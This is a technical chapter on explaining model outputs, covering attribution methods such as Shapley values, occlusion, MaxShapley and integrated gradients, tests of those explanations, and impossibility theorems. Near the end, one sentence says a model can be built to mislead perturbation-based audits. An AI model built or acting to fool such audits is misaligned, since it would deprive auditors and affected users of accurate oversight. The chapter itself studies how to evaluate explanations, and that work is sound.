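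Caching can avoid some of the repeated computation. Most generative language models process text from left to right, so removing sentence 60 of the lease doesn't affect how the model processes the first 59. The program can store the intermediate results for those sentences and resume from the gap. Averaged over all positions, this roughly halves the amount of text the model has to process. Caching gives the same scores as a full run, but it requires control over the model or a provider that does the caching. It hardly helps ContextCite, because a random mask usually removes one of the first few sentences. It also doesn't work for models such as BERT, which process text in both directions.

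The other shortcut is to run a smaller model in place of the large one. If the smaller model needs a tenth of the computation per token, so does the explanation. This assumes that both models rely on the same parts of the text, which may fail when the larger model learned a fact in training that the smaller one has to get from the prompt. The removals are still real interventions, but they show what caused the smaller model's output rather than the larger one's. An explainer can use the smaller model to choose a few candidate sentences, then remove those from the larger model's prompt to measure their effects.

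### Judging sources without removing them

MaxShapley goes further and removes nothing at all. Patel and colleagues designed it for search engines that answer questions with a language model, so that the engine's operator could pay publishers according to their contribution. The method needs only the question, the sources and the answer:

1. A language model, which need not be the one that wrote the answer, splits the answer into key points.
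2. It scores how well each source supports each key point.
3. The value of a set of sources for a key point is the score of the best source in the set.
4. The program calculates the Shapley values of these set values and averages them over the key points.

The last step needs no further runs, because the Shapley values have a simple form when only the best source counts. Suppose three sources support a key point with scores of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9. All three cover the support from 0 to 0.3, so each gets a third of it, or 0.1. Only the last two cover the remaining 0.6, so each gets another 0.3. The Shapley values are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, and duplicate sources share the credit.

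Patel and colleagues compared MaxShapley with KernelSHAP on about 100 questions from each of three datasets, with six sources per question. KernelSHAP reran the search model on subsets of the sources, and a language model graded the new answers. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining two facts, KernelSHAP needed at least 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley to do about as well at identifying the sources that human annotators had marked as relevant. To match MaxShapley's agreement with the exact Shapley values, it needed 7 to 9 times as many tokens on MuSiQue and HotpotQA, and 4 times as many on MS MARCO, a dataset of web searches.

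MaxShapley saves computation, but its scores measure something different from KernelSHAP's. KernelSHAP's scores summarise how the answers changed when sources were removed. MaxShapley's scores summarise a language model's ratings of how well each source supports the answer, which is corroborative attribution. If the search model misread a source, that source may get no credit for the resulting error. A source that states the answer gets full credit even when the search model could already answer without it and the source had no influence.

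The human labels have the same limitation, since the annotators judged whether sources were relevant, not whether the model had used them. Agreement with the exact Shapley values is better evidence of influence, because those values are computed by removing sources. This agreement was strong on two datasets and moderate on MS MARCO. Support may still be a reasonable basis for paying publishers, but an auditor who wants to know what caused an answer has to remove sources.

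### What deletion does to the remaining text

Deleting a sentence can change the meaning of the remaining sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give an example in which John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Deleting the sentence about Charlie changes the referent of "he" from Charlie to John. If the model's answer then changes, the cause may be the missing sentence or the new meaning of the next one. Running the model without the sentence correctly measures the effect of the deletion, but the score assigns all of that effect to the sentence about Charlie.

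Deleting single words causes more problems because it can leave a fragment unlike anything in the training data, or a normal sentence with the opposite meaning. Without "never", the line in the film review becomes "her acting fails to impress".

In *Shapley in Context*, Chen and Guo (2026) replace phrases with neutral wording to keep the text readable. They studied FinBERT, a model that rates the tone of financial text from −1 to 1. A statement that a company "reported strong earnings for this quarter" scored 0.94. Replacing the words after "reported" with the neutral "financial statement for this year" lowered the score to −0.04. The Shapley values were 0.95 for "strong", 0.05 for "earnings" and −0.02 for "for this quarter". These values are easy to interpret because the reader knows what each phrase was compared with. But someone has to write the neutral version, which is impractical for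 a lease of 100 sentences.

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, let the model supply the alternatives. Their score for a token compares the probability of the answer under the full prompt with its probability when the token's value is unknown:

$$A_\mu = \log \frac{p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt})}{p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt with token } \mu \text{ unknown})} .$$

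The denominator averages over every token that could fill that position, weighted by the probability the model assigns it given the rest of the prompt. This is a form of conditional sampling, so the score measures how much information the token adds. In "the United States of America", the word "States" would score close to zero because the other words make it easy to guess, even if deleting it would disrupt the model's output. The full average has a term for every token in the vocabulary. It also requires log-probabilities for text that the user chooses, which are easy to obtain only when the user runs the model locally. The researchers applied the score to eight models but only seven prompts.

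### Answers the model already knows

Sometimes no sentence in the prompt gets a high score, even though one of them states the answer. If the prompt contains an article about France and asks for the capital, removing the sentence about Paris will hardly change the answer, because the model learned it in training. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that this may surprise users, but the low score correctly measures how much the sentence contributed to the answer.

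If the model learned a fact in training, that knowledge acts like another copy of the fact, but masking can't remove it. Masking larger groups can therefore show that two sentences of a lease are redundant with each other, but not that a sentence is redundant with what the model learned in training. To detect this, the explainer can remove the whole document and score the original answer again. If the answer's probability stays high, the model didn't need the document to produce it. If the probability collapses but no single sentence has much effect, the document probably states the fact more than once.

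A sentence in an answer can also depend on the sentences before it. Suppose a prompt gives a man's year of birth but not his age, and the model writes that he was born in 1990 and then that he is 34. When the explainer scores the second sentence, it leaves the first in place, so the model can work out the age without the prompt. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that their method may then find no source for the age. Scoring both sentences together would identify the source, because removing the year of birth from the prompt lowers the probability of the first sentence.

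## Testing an explanation before relying on it

A feature can get a high score because the model relies on it, but also because the masks were an unlucky sample, the replacement value was strange, or the formula averaged very different effects. Several checks help to tell these apart. The table lists them roughly in order of cost, for an image explainer that uses 49 regions and 4,000 random masks:

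| Check | Cost | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Make the change that the explanation implies | 1 forward pass | The output does not change as expected |
| Remove features in ranked order | Up to 49 forward passes per ranking | The output falls no faster than with a random order |
| Repeat with a new random seed | 4,000 forward passes | The top features change |
| Change the replacement value | 4,000 forward passes | The top features change |
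| Randomise the model's weights | 4,000 forward passes and access to the weights | The scores hardly change |
| Plant a feature that must matter | Usually training a new model | The planted feature gets a low score |
| Retrain without the top features | Dozens of training runs | Accuracy falls no further than after random removals |

### Checks that need only queries

The check that takes the least computation is to make the input change that seems to follow from the explanation and run the model again. For the rejected loan applicant, one run with the missed payment set to "no" shows that clearing it would not lower her risk score, even though the missed payment has a Shapley value of 0.5.

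Repeating the explanation with a new seed shows how much of a ranking is due to chance. In the three-feature model, 100 random masks gave the average effect of $x_1$ a standard error of about 0.09. If two features have true effects of 0.5 and 0.4, and each estimate has an independent error of that size, they will appear in the wrong order about one time in five. Using more masks would make this mistake less likely. Repetition can't test methods without randomness, such as occlusion, because they return the same scores every time, even when those scores are misleading.

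Rerunning an explanation with a different replacement value can reveal errors that rerunning it with a new random seed would not. If the top-ranked regions change when the image is perturbed with a blur instead of grey squares, the first map may have reflected the model's reaction to the grey squares, or it may have correctly measured a different effect.

### Deletion, insertion and mu-fidelity

Deletion and insertion scores summarize ranked removal as the area under the curve of the model's output. Deletion removes the highest-scored features first, so a smaller area is better, while insertion restores them first, so a larger area is better.

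The two can disagree even on the three-feature model, $\min(1, x_1 + x_2) + 0.5\,x_3$. With the horizontal axis running from 0 to 1 and straight lines between the points, three possible rankings give:

| Ranking | Output during deletion | Deletion score | Output during insertion | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_3, x_1, x_2$ | 1.5, 1, 1, 0 | 0.92 | 0, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 0.92 |
| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 1.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.92 | 0, 1, 1, 1.5 | 0.92 |
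| $x_1, x_3, x_2$ | 1.5, 1.5, 1, 0 | 1.08 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.08 |

The last ranking is the best on insertion and the worst on deletion. Restoring $x_1$ and $x_3$ is enough to bring back the full output, so ranking the redundant $x_2$ last helps the insertion score. During deletion, $x_2$ keeps the output up after $x_1$ and $x_3$ are gone.

Mu-fidelity tests the sizes of the scores as well as their order. It takes random sets of $k$ features and calculates the correlation between the sum of their scores and the drop in output when the explainer replaces the whole set:

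$$\mu F = \operatorname{corr}_{|S| = k}\Bigl(\sum_{i \in S} \phi_i,\; f(x) - f(x \text{ with } S \text{ replaced})\Bigr).$$

A value of 1 is best, but the choice of $k$ can reverse which method scores higher. When $k = 1$, removing $x_1$, $x_2$ or $x_3$ lowers the output by 0, 0 or 0.5 respectively, so the occlusion scores (0, 0, 0.5) have a correlation of 1 and the total Sobol indices (0.5, 0.5, 0.25) have a correlation of −1. When $k = 2$, removing $x_1$ and $x_2$ lowers the output by 1 and removing either of the other pairs lowers it by 0.5, so the correlations are 1 for the Sobol indices and −1 for occlusion. Occlusion does best when $k = 1$ because the test then removes one feature at a time, as occlusion does.

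A related measure, infidelity, averages the squared difference between the change the scores predict and the actual change. Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025) found in *The Directed Prediction Change* that infidelity estimates varied a lot between repeats unless they used many random samples, so this test may also need to be checked with a new seed.

### How a test can favour an explainer

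All of these measures perturb the input, so they share the weaknesses of the explainers they evaluate. If a classifier mistakes grey squares for parts of a crossword, an explainer that greys out patches will give high scores to the patches where greying causes this mistake. A deletion test that also uses grey will then confirm those scores. Testing with a different replacement avoids this, but the explainer may then do badly only because its scores describe the effect of grey and not of the new replacement.

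A deletion test can give an advantage to methods that share its baseline, even when the model behaves well. In the investment model, $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, the gradient correctly ranks the second investment higher, while integrated gradients ranks the first higher. With a baseline of zero, removing the first investment lowers the output by 105,000 dollars, while removing the second lowers it by only 10,000. Integrated gradients does better on the test because both measure the distance from the same baseline.

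Iselborn and colleagues show that this happens in practice. They trained linear models and neural networks on credit records and on images of skin lesions, then compared seven explainers by ranked removal. The gradient gives a linear model's slopes exactly, yet on the linear models it did hardly better than random scores. They also prove that scores are optimal under this test if the scores of any group of features add up to the effect of removing that group, and the ranking stays the same as features are removed. On a linear model, integrated gradients meets both conditions.

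Their remedy is to multiply each change in output by the signs of the feature's score and of the change made to the feature. A feature with a positive slope then gets credit if the output rises when the test raises its value. In their image tests, this takes 40 model evaluations per explanation, compared with 640 for infidelity. The remedy corrects the direction of each change but not its size. In the investment example, both slopes are positive and both amounts fall to zero, so the signs are the same for both features and the ranking from integrated gradients still scores better on the test.

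Tan, in *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations*, suggests a different test, which masks parts of the image at random and records how much the prediction and the explanation each change. If both react to the same regions, the explanation gets a high score. However, a linear model has the same gradient for every input, so its gradient map would never change and could not show this agreement, even though it gives the slopes exactly. The test also needs a new explanation for each of 5,000 masks. With RISE at 8,000 model runs per explanation, that would take 40 million runs for one image. Tan left perturbation explainers out because of the time they would need.

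### Gradients and perturbations on the same tests

In 2021, Fel and colleagues ran the deletion test on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, with grey as the replacement. The results are old, but they show how much the outcome depends on the network and the kind of input. Lower is better:

| Method | ResNet50V2 | VGG16 | EfficientNet | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.123 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.093 |
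| Sobol indices | 0.121 | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.107 |
| RISE | 0.127 | 0.121 | 0.119 | 0.114 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.141 | 0.118 | 0.130 | 0.122 |
| Plain gradient | 0.174 | 0.134 | 0.105 | 0.125 |
| Random removal | 0.235 | 0.168 | 0.124 | 0.137 |
| Occlusion | 0.350 | 0.357 | 0.252 | 0.357 |

Sobol indices did slightly better than integrated gradients on ResNet50V2 and worse on the other three networks. Neither family of methods was best overall, and on EfficientNet even Grad-CAM did worse than removing pixels at random.

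Occlusion ranked last on every image network but first on text. Fel and colleagues removed up to 20 words from film reviews, starting with the highest-scored, and measured how well a classifier still performed, so lower scores are better. On BERT, occlusion scored 0.531, the signed Sobol indices 0.598 and the best gradient method 0.682. On an LSTM, an older kind of language network, occlusion scored 0.440 and the best gradient method 0.529.

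The text test suits occlusion because it removes single words from a complete review, as occlusion does to calculate its scores. With masks that removed far fewer words than usual, the Sobol score on BERT improved to 0.527, about the same as occlusion's.

On images, covering one patch often changes little, so occlusion's scores can be too small or erratic to give a useful ranking. The interactions that occlusion misses, which Fel and colleagues blame, cannot be the whole explanation, because first-order Sobol indices also leave them out and still scored 0.170 on ResNet50V2, compared with 0.350 for occlusion (lower is better). Part of the gap between occlusion and random removal probably comes from the shape of the removed area. Grey dots scattered over a photograph damage every part of it, whereas a badly chosen grey block can leave the whole object intact.

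### Does deletion measure the explanation?

A newer comparison, by Chockler and colleagues in 2026, gives nearly opposite rankings on insertion and deletion. They divided each score by the model's confidence in the complete image, so an insertion score can exceed 1 if a partial image makes the model more confident. These are the results for ResNet50 on ImageNet photographs. GradientSHAP is a method that approximates Shapley values with gradients:

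| Explainer | Access | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | Queries | 1.11 | 0.34 |
| Grad-CAM | Internals | 1.01 | 0.41 |
| LIME | Queries | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| RISE | Queries | 0.89 | 0.37 |
| GradientSHAP | Gradients | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| KernelSHAP | Queries | 0.25 | 0.26 |

Chockler and colleagues argue that a low deletion score reflects how the model treats an image more than how good the explanation is. ReX's map of a photograph of starfish had an excellent insertion score of 0.97 but a deletion score of 0.32. The photograph has four separate explanations, so the model kept the label until the test had removed pixels from all four. A photograph of a bison had only one explanation, and its deletion score was 0.1.

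This is the same effect as the redundant $x_2$ in the three-feature model, so the argument is sound but incomplete. The explainers in the table were all tested on the same network and photographs, yet their deletion scores ranged from 0.10 to 0.41, so the score must also depend on the explanation. Chockler and colleagues suggest that methods with low deletion scores remove pixels almost at random once they have removed the first explanation, which breaks up the others. This is consistent with the 2021 tests, where random removal did better than occlusion, and it would mean that scattered maps get better deletion scores.

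The insertion metric suits ReX's search for small sufficient sets, but ReX does not always score highest on it. On a vision transformer, LIME scored higher than ReX on all four sets of photographs. Grad-CAM ranked second on ResNet50, but its ImageNet score fell to 0.29 on the transformer, compared with 0.73 for LIME. Users choosing between explainers should test them on the network they want to explain.

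Some studies avoid the problem of removal by comparing maps with boxes people have drawn around objects. This measures whether an explanation looks reasonable to a person, not whether it shows what the model used. Fel and colleagues point out that a correct explanation can score badly when the model is wrong, since the reason for the mistake may lie outside the box. A correct map of the classifier that recognised horses by a watermark would also score badly.

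### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test that changes the network instead of the input. The tester explains the network's prediction for an input, replaces the trained weights with random numbers, and explains the new prediction for the same input. If the explanation stays the same, it cannot depend on what the network learned.

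"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomised a trained network's layers one after another, starting at the output. Maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Maps from Guided Backprop, a gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network, did not change even when every layer was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the shapes in a picture without using a model.

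The outline of a bird stayed visible in the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input after the researchers had randomised several layers, but the correlation between the original and new signed scores fell to about zero almost at once. Both methods multiply the gradients by the input's distance from the baseline, so the image remains visible even when the gradients are meaningless. A tester who only looks at the maps could miss the change.

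In a version of the test that takes more computation, Adebayo and colleagues trained a second network on the same images with shuffled labels. This network can memorise the labels, but they have no real connection to the images. A map that looks the same for both networks does not explain the connection the first one learned.

The methods described in the study all use gradients. Perturbation explainers should usually pass the test too, because their scores come from the model's outputs, which change when the weights are randomized. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) reports that every explainer in its comparison passed on synthetic images. LIME's maps may still need careful interpretation, since its superpixel borders follow the picture regardless of the model.

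Passing the test shows only that the scores depend on the weights. Occlusion would pass, even though it gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ a score of 0 each in the three-feature model. The test also requires access to the weights, so API users cannot run it.

### Planting a feature

Testers can learn more by building a case with a known answer. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) did this with images containing more than one object, such as a digit and a geometric shape. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the shape. A good explainer should highlight the digit for the first network and the shape for the second, although both receive the same image.

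Guided Backprop passed this test. In an ordinary photograph with one object, the maps for a trained network and a random one may look alike because both follow the object's edges. With two objects, the maps can differ. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* therefore concludes that the result of weight randomisation depends on the task, and that this kind of test gives no reason to prefer the plain gradient to Guided Backprop.

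The tester has to confirm that the network uses the planted object, for example by swapping the digit and seeing whether the answer changes, because a low score would be correct for an object the network ignores. Planting something irrelevant, such as the black patches that Chockler and colleagues added to photographs, takes less work because it needs no new training. An explainer can pass either kind of test and still fail on features that are harder to see than a digit or a black patch.

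### Retraining without the top features

Removing features confuses a model partly because it has never seen such inputs. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) tried to take this out of the test with a procedure called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It works as follows:

1. Explain the model's prediction for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace a fixed share of each image's highest-scored pixels, for example 50%.
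3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered images.
4. Measure its accuracy. A larger drop means a better explanation.

The procedure trains five models for each explainer and each share of removed pixels, so comparing three explainers at nine levels takes 135 training runs. The explanations also have to be computed, and RISE would need more than 10 billion forward passes to explain ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million training photographs. At 1.6 milliseconds per pass, as in the 2021 timings, this would take over six months on one graphics card.

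A drop in accuracy shows that the removed pixels carried information that the new model could not find elsewhere. The absence of a drop is harder to interpret, because *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* acknowledges that if several features are completely redundant, accuracy may stay up until all of them are gone. An explanation could correctly identify the one copy that the original model used, yet accuracy would not drop because the new model would learn to use another. ROAR therefore tests which features are informative in the data, whereas an attribution describes how one existing model uses them.

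In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues found another source of error. An image of one class often contains pixels that support a different class more strongly, such as fur that could belong to a wolf or a husky. These pixels can get negative scores, so ROAR leaves them in place, and the retrained model learns to recognise the object from them. When the researchers removed 90% of the pixels, all three gradient methods they tested did worse than random removal.

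One proposed test of an explanation keeps the pixels it scores highest and removes the rest. The test replaces full retraining with a short update of the network's last layer, which makes it about 100 times as fast as full retraining with the same pixels kept. In this version of the test, integrated gradients consistently beat SmoothGrad and the plain gradient on three small image datasets.

That result supports the new test less than it seems to. Cai and colleagues expected integrated gradients to score best because it compares the input with a baseline, and they took its success as a sign that the test works. But the test fills the removed areas with the same baseline, which gives integrated gradients the advantage that Iselborn and colleagues describe. The larger experiments are more informative because they did not all go as expected. In those experiments, the gap in accuracy between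 keeping important pixels and removing them was 21.5 for integrated gradients on ResNet50 but only 3.3 on SwinT, a vision transformer. One reason may be that opposing effects cancel. For example, integrated gradients gives both features of $(x_1 - x_2)^2$ a score of 0 at the input $(1, 1)$ with a baseline of zero, although removing either one raises the output from 0 to 1.

ROAR also seems to give blurry maps better scores, a bias that *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) describes as persistent. An experiment on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) is consistent with this. When integrated gradients chose which pixels to remove, accuracy did not fall until 70% of them were gone. Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations, whose maps are smooth, did much better, and the researchers'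 own method matched those two once they smoothed its maps. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so a retrained model may fill in scattered gaps from the remaining pixels, while a smooth map removes whole areas. Without retraining, scattered gaps seem to harm the model's predictions most, so the same map could score well on deletion and badly on ROAR.

Retraining can also change which features belong in a correct explanation. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, claims that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The core of its proof assumes only that there are equally good models that rely on different features. If the lender's March model uses one of two duplicate columns and its April model uses the other, a faithful explanation has to change too, and a tester should not count that change as a fault in the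 explainer.

### Impossibility theorems

Even an explainer that passes every test may be unable to answer the user's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for SHAP, integrated gradients and every other method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score that its own function would give it.

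The theorem concerns the model's behaviour near the input, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower an applicant's risk score. It requires that the feature can vary over an interval around its current value and that the baseline lies at least partly outside this interval. The model must also come from a class flexible enough to combine almost any behaviour inside the interval with almost any behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models do not.

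The score that a complete method gives a feature does not show whether a small increase in that feature would raise or lower the output. Two models with one feature, $x$, illustrate this. The input is 1 and the baseline is 0. The first model returns $x$. The second rises from 0 to 1.5 as $x$ goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls in a straight line, reaching 1 at $x = 1$ and continuing down. Both outputs differ by 1 between the baseline and the input, so every complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both models. Yet a small increase in $x$ from 1 raises the first output and lowers the second.

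Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to many features. They show that no rule for reading the scores can guarantee better results than random guessing across all the models in the class, whether the task is to decide if a feature should be increased or decreased or to decide if the output reacts to it at all. As an example of the mistake, they cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival in the trial.

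Bilodeau and colleagues examined whether the scores are still a useful guide to typical models, since a guarantee across all models must cover even those that nobody would train. The methods also failed on average in their experiments on eight standard datasets and in their analysis of randomly chosen polynomials. The plain gradient does better for very small changes because it does not depend on the model's behaviour at a distant baseline, but it gives no guarantee for larger changes.

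The scores are still correct despite the theorem. In the example, replacing 1 with 0 does lower both outputs by 1. The theorem also does not apply directly to the loan model's yes-or-no fields, where the only possible change is to the replacement value.

The theorem limits what a user can learn from the scores alone, so it does not apply to querying the model directly. A user can distinguish the two one-feature models by running each with $x = 1.1$, since the first returns 1.1 and the second 0.9. If an applicant wants to know how a 5,000-dollar rise in income would change her risk score, she can run the model again with the higher income and the other fields unchanged to get the model's exact answer.

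Broader questions require more runs of the model. To find out whether any income between 30,000 and 60,000 would change the decision, the user has to try many values, and the model could still behave differently between them. Repeated querying also becomes impractical when the user wants to vary many features together. Bilodeau and colleagues call repeated querying brute force, but recommend it once the user has said exactly which behaviour matters. However, a model can be built to mislead perturbation-based audits.

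### Whether explanations help people predict a model

The tests so far compare an explanation with a model or with data. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) instead tests whether explanations help people understand a model well enough to predict what it will do. This is a stricter standard than whether an explanation seems convincing, because people who are convinced but don't understand the model will still predict its behavior badly.

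The experiments had 1,150 participants and covered three realistic situations. The usefulness of attribution methods varied widely between situations. Colin and colleagues conclude that improving the scores of existing methods is not enough, and that people also need other kinds of information about a model. The study is much larger than the one in which 27 students looked at LIME's explanations of huskies and wolves, and its results are less encouraging.

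Fel later considered two possible reasons why heat maps help so little in complicated cases. One is that image models may reason too differently from people for a map of their evidence to make sense. The other is that a map shows where the evidence is but not what the model detects there. If a classifier relies on the face to recognise both huskies and wolves, the maps for the two animals may look the same. They would not show whether the classifier was using the eyes, the markings or the shape of the muzzle.
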